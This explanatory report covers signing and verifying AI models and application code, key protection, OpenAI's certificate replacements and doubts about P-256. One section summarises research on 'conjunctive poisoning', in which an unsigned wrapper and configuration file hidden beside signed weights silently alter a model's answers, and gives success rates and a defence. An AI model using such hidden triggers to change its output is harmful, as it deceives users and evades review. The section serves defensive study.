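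Attacks also seem rare enough that most small projects may never face one, but a single successful attack that steals a release token puts every user of the software at risk, as Cline found. Cline removed its AI triage and plans to allow only read-only automation without shell access.

Most of the limits slow the agents little. A triage bot without a shell labels issues just as fast, and Pasquini and colleagues found almost no loss from removing outsiders' text from logs. Stripping HTML comments is more disruptive for projects that coordinate their agents through notes hidden in those comments, because they would have to move the notes to a file that only trusted accounts can edit.

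A cautious model can block an attack by not answering, but the bug report then goes unprocessed. In the replayed attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and to six even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. Unanswered items should therefore go to a person.

Approvals are the main source of delay. Suppose the AIOps agent handles 60 faults a month and can fix 45 of them with a restart, which needs no approval. If someone takes 15 minutes to approve each of the other 15 repairs, faults last a total of 3.75 hours longer each month. That delay is acceptable for a tool that drafts replies for support staff. A hospital or payment service might not accept it, and could instead approve certain repairs in advance, such as switching to an already tested standby system. Installing software and changing permissions should still wait for a person, because one bad decision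 can give an attacker lasting access.

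## Signing models and verifying the signatures

A stored manifest of hashes lets the example company's own servers detect a changed model. It is less useful to outsiders, such as a customer who receives a copy, because they can't tell who wrote it. If the company signs the manifest, the customer can check who vouches for the files, wherever the copy came from.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others developed. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS tool, `model_signing`. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) introduced the OMS format that June.

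### What the signature file contains

OMS puts the signature in a separate file, normally called `model.sig`, so signing doesn't alter the model and works with any model format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the file's layers, which are easiest to follow from the inside out:

1. **File hashes.** The tool lists the path and hash of every file in the model's folder.
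2. **Statement.** It writes the list into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open standard for claims about software. A label in the statement identifies it as a model signature. There is also room for other facts, such as training details, but Maruseac and colleagues describe support for these as future work.
3. **Envelope.** The statement and the signature over it go into one package, called a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), so that they can't get separated.
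4. **Bundle.** The outer layer adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. With keyless signing, this is the short-lived certificate and proof of an entry in the transparency log. With other methods, it is the public key or a chain of certificates.

The tool signs only the statement, usually a few kilobytes, so nearly all the computing time goes into hashing the files. The statement is encoded but not encrypted, so anyone can decode it to see which files the signature covers. That is worth doing before relying on an unfamiliar publisher's signature, because some publishers sign only part of a model.

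### Signing the example model

Suppose the company's finished model is in a folder called `support-v12`, which contains the GGUF file and a reviewed chat template. A separate job in GitHub Actions signs the folder through Sigstore:

```
model_signing sign sigstore support-v12 \
  --signature support-v12.sig \
  --use_ambient_credentials
```

The last option tells the tool to use the pipeline's own identity, which it otherwise ignores. The job then goes through these steps:

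1. It asks GitHub for an identity token. A person signing from a laptop would instead log in through a browser with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account.
2. The tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow for a few minutes.
3. The tool hashes the files, writes the statement and signs it with the private key.
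4. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor records them and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
5. The tool saves everything in `support-v12.sig` and discards the private key.

The certificate soon expires, but users can still verify the signature years later. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate and the log proof stay with the model. The log's timestamp shows that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid.

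CoSAI recommends signing a model straight after training and again at publication. The company can do this with two workflows, `candidate.yml` after quantization and `release.yml` after the model has passed its tests and a second person has approved it. Production servers should accept only the signature from `release.yml`. Otherwise they would also accept a genuine model that failed its tests.

### Verifying it

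Before a server loads the model, it runs this command:

```
model_signing verify sigstore support-v12 \
  --signature support-v12.sig \
  --identity "$SIGNER" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The company sets `$SIGNER` to the full address of its release workflow, which ends in `.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`. It sets `$PROVIDER` to the address of GitHub's token service for pipelines. Both settings belong in the same protected repository as the manifest.

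The tool checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the certificate names the expected workflow and provider. It checks the log proof and the signature on the statement. Finally, it hashes the files in the folder and compares them with the signed list. If any check fails, the server should not load the model.

Red Hat tried this with one of IBM's Granite models. When the tester signed the model and then deleted `config.json`, verification failed with a "signature mismatch" error. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, however, the command in version 1.0 of the tool reported success even when verification had failed, so a script that relied on it would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents a later version, from October 2025. The company should test its own pipeline with a deliberately altered model, and repeat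 the test after each upgrade, to catch similar bugs.

Two features added in version 1.1.0 can weaken the check. The `--ignore_unsigned_files` option makes the tool accept files that aren't on the signed list, so an attacker could add a `chat_template.jinja` file with new instructions. The signature also now records which files the signer left out, so the tool can skip them. Skipping them is convenient for download records, but dangerous if the signer left out the template.

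Verification can also fail for a harmless reason. Some publishers offer a model in several formats and sign them together, so a user who downloads only the safetensors files will be missing some of the signed files. A company can avoid this by downloading and verifying the whole set once, then signing a smaller copy for its own servers.

### Stating whose signature to expect

Anyone with a free Google account can sign any model through Sigstore. An attacker could download the company's model, replace the chat template and sign the result with a new account. The signature and certificate would both be valid, and the log would contain the entry. Only the name on the certificate would be wrong, so a check for a valid signature alone would accept the altered model.

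The `--identity` and `--identity_provider` settings prevent this, but only if users fill them in correctly. According to Sigstore's documentation, verification has no sensible default because the tool can't determine whom a user trusts. A user in a hurry may copy the name from the signature file to make the command work, in which case the check accepts whoever signed the file.

For example, IBM tells users of its Granite models to expect a signature from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, made through IBM's login service. But *granitelib core r1.0*, IBM's collection of newer adapters, lists `Granite-sign@ibm.com`. A script that checks for the old address would reject the genuine new adapters. The right response is to look for the new address on IBM's own website, not on the hub.

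Finding out which signer to trust is an old problem. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, argues that newer signing tools distribute public keys even less well than PGP, an older system known for its difficulties with key distribution, and suspects that the newer tools' designers have given up on the problem. Sigstore makes signers easier to identify, because a person can judge an address at `ibm.com` better than a long random number. But someone still has to get the right address from a reliable source once and store it.

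Users also have to decide what to do when a model has no signature. If a publisher signs all its models, users should treat a missing signature as a failed check, because an attacker who can replace a model can usually delete its signature file too.

### Keyless signing, key pairs and certificates

OMS also works with an ordinary key pair or with a certificate from an organisation's own certificate authority. The file format is the same for each method, but the requirements for the signer differ.

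| | Keyless, through public Sigstore | Key pair | Organisational certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | The login or workflow | The private key, for as long as anyone trusts it | The private key, and the authority that issues certificates |
| What the verifier has to know | The expected identity and login provider | The right public key | The organisation's root certificate |
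| Signing without an internet connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verifying without an internet connection | Yes, with a stored copy of Sigstore's public keys | Yes | Yes |
| What the method makes public | The signer's identity, the time and the signature | Nothing | Nothing |

A key pair is the simplest method to set up. The company creates the keys with one command, signs with `model_signing sign key` and gives users the public key. Keeping the private key safe for years is the hard part. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out that a stolen key casts doubt on everything signed with it, and a lost key stops the pipeline. Red Hat adds that most teams faced with this work don't sign at all. `model_signing` also supports keeping the key on a hardware device.

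With a certificate, users need to store only the organisation's root certificate, and the organisation can replace individual signing keys without telling them. But the verifier may accept any certificate that the authority has issued, so a separate authority for model signing is a better choice than one that also serves other departments.

The commands for this method in NVIDIA's instructions and in the introduction by Maruseac and colleagues omit the word `certificate`, so the tool defaults to Sigstore verification. The command should begin with `model_signing verify certificate`. Red Hat's version of the tool spells some options differently, such as `--identity-provider` with a hyphen (Red Hat, *Model Transparency*).

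Google (2025) recommends keyless signing as the default because it leaves developers with no long-lived keys to manage. One objection is that everyone depends on a central service, but Josefsson doesn't consider this a major problem because independent monitors can watch the service's public log. Privacy may matter more to some companies. The log permanently shows an employee's email address or the names of a repository and workflow, which could reveal an unannounced product. A company can run a private Sigstore service instead, but then outsiders can't watch its log.

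Keyless signing from a workflow suits the example company because its pipeline is already on GitHub and a workflow identity doesn't change when an employee leaves. A company whose build machines have no internet access would do better with a certificate and a key stored in a hardware device. All these methods currently use elliptic-curve signatures, which will eventually need quantum-resistant replacements.

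### CoSAI's maturity levels

A signature on the finished model doesn't show how the company made it. CoSAI describes three maturity levels, and the higher levels add more of this history.

| Level | What it involves | What the example company would sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Basic artifact integrity | A signature links the model's files to whoever made them | The folder with the GGUF file and template |
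| 2: Signature chaining and lineage | Signatures also connect the model to the parts it came from | Links to the fine-tuned weights, Meta's base model and the snapshot of support records |
| 3: Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Signed records describe the training and test results, and automated rules use them | Training details and test scores, which a server checks before it accepts the model |

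The `model_signing` tool is enough for level 1, but the higher levels need other signed records and cooperation from suppliers. If a base model has no signature, the chain can only start with the company's own record of what it downloaded. A third party's quantized file may have a valid signature, but, as Liu and Tsai note, no signature connects it to the original weights.

CoSAI expects that companies at different levels will have to work together, so a company with strict rules needs a fallback for suppliers that offer only basic signatures. Level 1 is useful on its own because it exposes any replacement of the model between signing and loading.

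### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt OMS. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA uses a private key and a public certificate, and the catalogue marks signed models with a badge. One of them is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature proves that NVIDIA published the copy, but users have to trust that NVIDIA started with Meta's real files.

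NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. As with hashes, users should compare the certificate once with a copy from another source, then keep using the saved copy.

Google's Kaggle, another model hub, tested automatic signing. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025), authors upload a model as usual, and the hub signs it in the name of their account and displays the result. The case study says that OMS is integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment.

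If the hub signs models at upload, authors don't have to do anything, so models could be signed even when their authors would never sign them themselves. But this doesn't detect changes made between training and upload, and users have to trust the hub again. Someone who took over an author's account could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it. An intruder inside the hub might be able to sign for any author. Authors could at least find unexpected signatures in the public log. Large publishers should sign their own models before upload, and the hub can check those signatures.

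IBM began signing its models in October 2025, starting with Granite 4.0. It signs every version of that model on Hugging Face but still describes model signing as experimental. Red Hat sells support for similar tools. In March 2026 it released a preview of software that checks models before they run on its OpenShift platform (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026)), and in June it made its signing tool generally available (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026)).

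Hugging Face hosts IBM's signature files, but users following IBM's instructions run the check themselves. OpenSSF's case study names the NVIDIA and Google hubs as adopters and doesn't mention Hugging Face. In 2023, Google was already working on badges for signed models and on building verification into the libraries that load them. Automatic checks in those libraries would probably help more than badges, because users wouldn't have to remember to look.

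Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, or of the users who verify them. The closest measurements are for ordinary software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether AI coding assistants verify research software before installing it. In 2,114 trials, they never verified a signature or attestation. In 192 trials with packages deliberately given a signature from the wrong issuer, the assistants downloaded the signature or key only once, and they never got far enough to notice the wrong issuer.

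*Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes AI agents made to release and pipeline files in real projects. Only 23 (0.24%) mentioned a signature-verification tool, but the rest didn't necessarily skip a check, since many of those files may have had nothing to verify. Seven of the 23 changes added verification and none removed or weakened it, so agents didn't seem to be disabling these checks, although there were very few to disable.

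Both results suggest that publishing more signatures won't help much unless a program checks them automatically. The example company can make verification part of its model server's start-up, so neither a person nor an AI assistant has to remember to do it.

### Signed models that are unsafe, stolen or out of date

Critics of model signing point out that a signature doesn't make a model safe. Whoever ran the Mir2k account could have signed both of its malicious models with a free login, and the models would have been just as dangerous. CoSAI agrees that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Its remedy is to stop trusting a dishonest signer, which does little against an attacker who can open another account.

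Signing also depends on the security of the system that does it. Google's argument for signing during training holds only if nobody has compromised the training machines. If someone has, the pipeline will sign an altered model just as it would an unaltered one.

A stolen login or hijacked workflow causes the same problem, as happened with the signed releases from TanStack and LiteLLM in 2026. The log records a rogue insider's release but does not block it, so Sigstore goes too far in describing the log as a way to stop insiders from releasing models as if the company had signed them. One signer can also sign two different models and send them to different customers, despite Google's argument that the log ensures every user gets the same model. Others may notice the second signature in the log.

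Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and is developing a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions. If the example company releases one model a month, it should expect 12 log entries a year from `release.yml` and investigate any others. By the time it finds an unexpected entry, users may already have the bad model. Revoking the certificate would not help, since it expired minutes after the signing. The company has to configure its servers to reject that model's hash.

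Attackers can also exploit old signatures. Suppose version 9 of the support model sometimes revealed one customer's details to another, and version 10 fixed this. The signature on version 9 is still valid, so an attacker who can write to the server's storage could put the old model back. Checking the signer's name won't detect this. The deployment settings should also include the manifest hash of the version the server is supposed to run.

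### Signing the weights but not the files around them

A signature protects only the files on its list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, examined what an attacker can do when publishers sign the weights but leave other files unsigned. The attack uses two of the unsigned files: a wrapper program that prepares the model's input and edits its output, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads.

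The researchers compared four versions of these files. One was clean. In another, the configuration contained a readable condition for changing the answer. A third had a marker in the wrapper that triggered the change. The last, which gives the paper its name, changed the answer only if a hidden marker in the wrapper matched coded values in the configuration. A reviewer who read either file alone would have struggled to see what the two did together.

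The change was a harmless, visible banner or disclaimer added to the model's answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports tests on 15 models, including some that run only on their makers' servers. The hidden check worked correctly every time because it is ordinary program code and doesn't depend on the model. The next table shows how often the change appeared in the final answer for the five newest models.

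| Model | Without defences | With signed weights but an unsigned wrapper and configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 91% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 82% |

According to the paper, the figures below 100% in the last column come from the way programs display, read or filter the answers. Signing the weights did not stop the other fifth or so of the attacks, because that signature doesn't cover the wrapper and so can't prevent it from running. Scanning the wrapper or the configuration, or filtering prompts and answers, also left the change visible in 68% to 80% of cases for these models.

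Ordinary performance tests could easily miss such a change. In one test, accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The researchers also put a demonstration on Hugging Face and GitHub without triggering a security warning.

These numbers make the attack look more practical than it is. The hidden check needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper. The published files don't include that key, so an attacker would also need some influence over the victim's settings. The simpler version, with only a marker in the wrapper, doesn't need the key but is easier for a reviewer to find. In both cases the victim is running a stranger's program, which carries risks even when no AI model is involved.

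According to the paper, signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, provided the files were clean when the publisher signed them. This conclusion is based on how signatures work, not on a separate test.

The researchers built a defence called TIF-BAH for systems whose wrappers change after release. It compares the running wrapper's hash with a trusted one and records which wrapper handled each answer. It blocked the attack in their tests and added less than 0.5% to the response time. A company that can sign its wrapper and configuration before release has less need for it, although its records could still help an investigation.

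In the example system, the gateway is the wrapper. The signature on `support-v12` covers the GGUF file and the template, but not the gateway's code or settings. Someone who changed the gateway could add a false refund policy to every draft reply without invalidating the model's signature. The company therefore has to sign the gateway's container image too, and either include the settings in that image or sign them separately.

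## Signing application code and protecting the signing keys

The signatures on the example company's model and gateway protect its servers. Employees also run AI software on their own computers, such as the ChatGPT desktop app, command-line coding agents, and the drivers that let a local model use a graphics card. Operating systems have their own check of who made such programs. Unlike model signing, it is on by default, and most users notice it only when a program won't open.

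### How macOS and Windows check a program

A developer who distributes a Mac app outside Apple's App Store gets a certificate from Apple and signs the app with the matching private key. The developer then sends the signed app to Apple for notarization. Apple scans it automatically for malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket that the developer can attach to the app. When a user first opens the downloaded app, macOS checks the signature, the ticket and whether Apple has revoked the certificate.

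Notarization gives Apple another chance to stop malware signed with a developer's stolen private key. The thief also needs access to the notarization service, and Apple can refuse further requests. Apple's scan can miss malware, so a notarization ticket doesn't prove that an app is safe.

Developers sign Windows programs in a format called Authenticode, usually with certificates bought from commercial certificate authorities. Ordinary programs don't need a step like notarization, but drivers face stricter rules because many run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malware could control the whole machine. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced that Windows would by default load only kernel drivers that had passed Microsoft's programme. According to OSNews' *Microsoft removes trust for drivers signed with the cross signed driver program*, the change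 arrived with the April 2026 update, and Microsoft keeps a list of reputable older drivers that may still run.

Until then, Windows also accepted drivers from a signing programme that Microsoft had retired in 2021. Parkinsond explains in *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* that the kernel still trusted these drivers even though all of the programme's certificates had expired.

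As with keyless signing, a timestamp lets a program's signature keep passing the check after the developer's certificate expires. Here, a separate service provides the timestamp.

When a signing key is stolen, the remedy is to revoke its certificate. On Windows, the certificate authority can revoke a certificate from a particular date, and programs timestamped before that date stay valid. If the authority picks a date after the theft, any malware the thief signed and timestamped before that date stays valid too. On macOS, revoking a certificate can block every app signed with it, including genuine old releases.

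An administrator can check a Mac app by running `spctl --assess --verbose=2` followed by the app's path. For Windows, Spcnet.it's *Code signing di nuova generazione su Windows* (2026) recommends `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` for a quick check and `signtool verify /pa /v` to see the full certificate chain. As with models, the administrator also has to check the signer's name.

Command-line tools can bypass these checks. macOS applies the full check to files with a download mark, which web browsers add but programs such as curl and npm usually don't. A coding agent installed through npm therefore depends mainly on the registry's protections.

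Some companies' software accepts only one exact certificate, which it recognises by its hash, or thumbprint. It therefore rejects genuine programs when the publisher changes certificates. Microsoft had to replace the authority behind its own Windows signatures because the old certificate expired on 19 October 2026. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* tells developers to use Windows' approved functions instead of depending on a particular thumbprint, name, issuer or algorithm. For lists of permitted programs, Spcnet.it suggests rules based on the publisher, which keep working after a change of certificate.

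### Where to keep the private key

A code-signing certificate is public, but its private key must be kept secret, so a "stolen certificate" usually means a stolen key. The harm from a break-in depends largely on where the developer keeps that key.

The simplest place to keep a signing key is the pipeline's secret store, which gives a copy to each signing job. A hardware security module is a device that creates the key and signs with it but never releases it. The job sends the module a hash and gets back a signature. A remote signing service works the same way, except that a provider runs the hardware and the job authenticates over the internet, ideally with a short-lived identity token.

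| | Pipeline secret | Hardware module | Remote signing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What malicious code in the signing job can do | Copy the key and use it anywhere | Request signatures while it has access | Request signatures while it has access |
| How the company can find misuse | Look for signed malware in circulation | Compare the module's log with the list of releases | Compare the service's log with the list of releases |
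| What to do after a break-in | Replace the key and revoke the certificate | Cut off access, and revoke if the log shows an unexplained signature | The same |
| Main drawback | One leak can expose the key until someone revokes the certificate | Somebody has to maintain the device and its backup | Signing depends on the provider |

Storing the signing key in hardware doesn't stop an intruder from getting malware signed. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the attacker's release. The person who approves a signature should therefore compare the hash in the request with the hash of the package that passed the tests.

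If the example company makes a small desktop app for its support staff and releases it once a month, a remote signing service is probably the best choice. The company doesn't need to maintain any equipment, and it can check the service's log just as it checks Sigstore's log for its models.

### The Axios compromise and OpenAI's first replacement

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the JavaScript library Axios that stayed online for about three hours. A GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them, version 1.14.1. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser.

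OpenAI blames a misconfigured workflow, which referred to an action by a floating tag (a version label that can be moved) and set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have blocked the malicious Axios release. Pinning the action to a fixed version might not have blocked it, because a pinned action can still download new packages. If the signing job had installed no packages, Axios could not have run in the job that had the signing key.

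OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. A review of past notarizations showed nothing unexpected, and OpenAI found no malware signed in its name, but it replaced the certificate anyway.

OpenAI was right to replace the certificate, because its theft could do far more harm than replacing it. If OpenAI had estimated a 5% chance of theft, keeping the certificate would have meant accepting that chance that a criminal could sign fake ChatGPT apps, while replacing it required most users to install one update. Malware can also interfere with the records of the job it runs in, so the recorded timing can't completely rule out theft.

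OpenAI announced the replacement on 10 April but scheduled the full revocation for 8 May. Immediate revocation could have stopped macOS from opening genuine apps that people had just downloaded or were launching for the first time. The delay gave the apps' built-in updaters time to install new versions. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app by default, although a user could still override the block. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

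The delay was reasonable on a Mac because notarization provided a second barrier. Windows developers have less reason to wait because they usually have no such barrier and can choose a revocation date that leaves older programs valid.

Mac users had to install at least version 1.2026.051 of ChatGPT Desktop or the equivalent versions of the other products. A public deadline also gives criminals a pretext for sending fake updates. OpenAI told users to update inside the app or from its website, and to ignore installers from messages, advertisements or other download sites.

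### The second replacement, after TanStack

The attack on TanStack came three days after that deadline, and its malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached some of the internal source repositories they could open, which contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and stole a limited number of credentials. The company has not said whether the signing keys were among the stolen credentials, but it replaced all the keys and again found no misuse.

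After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started introducing a minimum package age and checks on the provenance of new packages, but the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. The minimum age would have mattered most, since the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance.

Keeping the keys in source repositories made the damage worse. Anyone who can read a repository can copy the keys in it, and so can any malware on their computer. Git also keeps a key in its history after someone deletes the file. A remote signing service would have kept the keys out of the repositories.

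| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | In a workflow that signed Mac apps | On two employees' devices |
| Signing keys exposed | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
| Evidence of theft | OpenAI thought it unlikely | Some credentials stolen, but OpenAI did not say which |
| Announcement | 10 April | 13 May |
| Deadline for Mac users | 8 May | 12 June |
| ChatGPT Desktop version in the notice | 1.2026.051, the first with the new certificate | 1.2026.118, the last with the old certificate |

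The version numbers in the last row are easy to misread because OpenAI's April notice listed the oldest versions that would keep working, while its May notice listed the newest versions that might stop working. Someone who read the May list as minimum versions could have installed ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.118 and then had trouble opening it after 12 June. Administrators should check which certificate was used to sign the installed app, as well as its version number.

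Only Mac users had to act. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it's probably because Apple signs the iPhone apps in its store and Windows can keep accepting programs signed before a revocation date.

### What to do when a signing key may have leaked

OpenAI's two responses suggest a procedure that a much smaller company can follow:

1. Decide by access, not by proof of theft. If malicious code ran where it could read the key, treat the key as stolen. If the key was in hardware, check the log for signatures that nobody can explain.
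2. Stop new signatures. Remove the key from the pipeline, close the intruder's access to any signing service, and ask Apple to refuse notarizations under the old certificate.
3. Compare everything signed or notarized since the break-in with the list of real releases.
4. Create a new key, preferably in hardware, and sign new builds on a clean machine. Test whether the installed app's updater accepts the new certificate, because an updater that expects the old thumbprint will reject the fix.
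5. Publish the first safe version of each product, where to get it and the date of revocation. Use the same kind of version list in every notice.
6. Revoke on that date, or at once if signed malware appears.

The company should practise the fourth step in advance. A month is enough time to send out an update, but it may not be enough if the company then finds that the updater can't install it.

### The December 2026 warnings about P-256

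Hardware can't protect a private key if an attacker can calculate it from the public key, which anyone can read in the certificate. Digital signatures depend on that calculation requiring far too much computing power to be practical. In December 2026 that assumption came into doubt for ECDSA P-256, a very common signature method based on elliptic curves.

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the advice. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum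 Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes all three statements.

Nobody has published the discoveries. Outsiders don't know what the attack is, how much it costs or which methods it affects, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that no public paper explains a weakness in P-256. The suspicion rests on several clues:

- The NSA asked organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this to mean that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the similar Ed25519, are broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA still accepts RSA, an older method, as a temporary measure.
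- The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. The rule covers websites, not signed programs.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had not seen the findings, but understood that they were a substantial advance in codebreaking on ordinary computers, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).
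- Schneier heard from an unnamed source that P-256 was "broken", but warns that cryptographers use the word for any method that is weaker than expected.

These clues make a weakness in P-256 likely, but they don't show that anyone can forge a signature today. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that the browser makers believe a practical attack exists (*Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, 2026). Hurst (2026) reasons in *Where else does P-256 live?* that Chrome would have blocked P-256 in every certificate if the attack required few resources.

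News reports often confused these discoveries with four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum methods, and don't break the methods in use. After assessing them, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### How much larger the new signatures are

NIST's main post-quantum signature method is ML-DSA. ML-DSA-65 suits general use, and the NSA requires the stronger ML-DSA-87 for national security systems. Both produce much longer signatures than P-256. The sizes below come from Hurst, Live Trading News' *KXCO Now Verifies ML-DSA-87 in Consensus* for ML-DSA-87, and Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* for SLH-DSA, an alternative built only on hash functions. The other columns are multiples of these sizes.

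| Method | One signature | 1,000 packages | A log with 100 million signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 KB | 6.4 GB |
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 256 KB | 26 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3.3 MB | 331 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 4.6 MB | 463 GB |
| SLH-DSA 128s | 7,856 bytes | 7.9 MB | 786 GB |

An ML-DSA-65 signature is 52 times as long as a P-256 signature, and an ML-DSA-87 signature is 72 times as long. The extra length makes no practical difference to a 5 GB model with one signature. It will matter more for package registries and transparency logs, which store and send huge numbers of signatures. Small devices may also lack the memory for them. Speed is less of a problem, because the smallest version of ML-DSA verifies slightly faster than Ed25519 in Cloudflare's comparison.

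A better argument for caution is that ML-DSA is new. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because people have studied the new methods much less than the old ones, so an AI might find more weaknesses in them. Anthropic said its results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. A group of more than 20 cryptographers reviewed the results and still recommended moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. thezvi quotes both statements in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

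The reviewers also encouraged combining methods that depend on different mathematics. For example, a publisher could sign each release with both RSA and ML-DSA, so that an attacker would have to break both. This works only if the verifier requires both signatures to be valid, because otherwise an attacker would need to break only the weaker method.

SLH-DSA does not use lattices, but in Cloudflare's table its 128s version takes 14,000 times as long to sign as the smallest ML-DSA. That is too slow for a busy web server, but a company that signs one model a month could easily wait the second or so that each signature probably takes.

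### Why long-lived keys come first

A forged signature is useful only while someone still trusts the key. A company can replace the key for its own model server in an afternoon, but a laptop or graphics card may contain a public key that its maker built in to check start-up software. If someone breaks the signature method, the device could accept forged updates for the rest of its life. The NSA warns that such signatures "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", in a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The agency wants buyers to ask for quantum-resistant protection before they buy the hardware.

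Forged signatures could also undermine old records. Suppose the example company needs to prove in 2035 which model it used in 2026. If people can forge P-256 signatures by then, they can produce a false record dated 2026, and a timestamp doesn't help if they can also forge the timestamp service's signature. The company would need a post-quantum signature or timestamp added before forgery became practical.

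Hurst's rule is that a key is more valuable to an attacker the longer it lasts and the more it signs. With keyless signing, an attacker who worked out a signer's short-lived key would still need a log record dated within the few minutes when the key was valid. The long-lived keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log are better targets, because an attacker with both keys could forge both the certificate and the log record.

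The suspected weakness does not affect SHA-256, so the company could still use its stored manifest hashes to detect a changed model, even if it could no longer trust the signature.

### Where the signing services stand

Microsoft has the clearest timetable for signed programs. It plans to move Windows to 3,072-bit RSA keys and a longer hash by the end of 2026, and to post-quantum signatures in 2027. Google has added quantum-resistant signatures to Android 17's start-up process and aims to complete its wider move by 2029, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*.

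*Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Apple's post-quantum commitments for website and email certificates. Those commitments don't cover the certificates that developers use to sign Mac apps.

Sigstore's tools normally create P-256 keys. The npm registry also signs packages with P-256, and PyPI's attestations rely on Sigstore. Neither Chrome's deadline nor the NSA's advisory sets a date for these services. Users can't switch to stronger signatures on their own, because the registry has to publish them and the installer has to be able to check them.

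Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore bug, involving unusual Ed25519 keys, that let someone with one stolen identity token keep signing permanently. The bug removed the main advantage of short-lived certificates, and exploiting it required no advance in codebreaking. Companies should therefore install security updates for their signing tools while they plan for new algorithms.

US deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography are getting closer. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must generally use quantum-resistant methods (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Other important federal systems have until the end of 2031 to replace their signatures (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). In October 2026, NIST decided to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every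 size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). NIST now plans an earlier schedule but hasn't given the dates.

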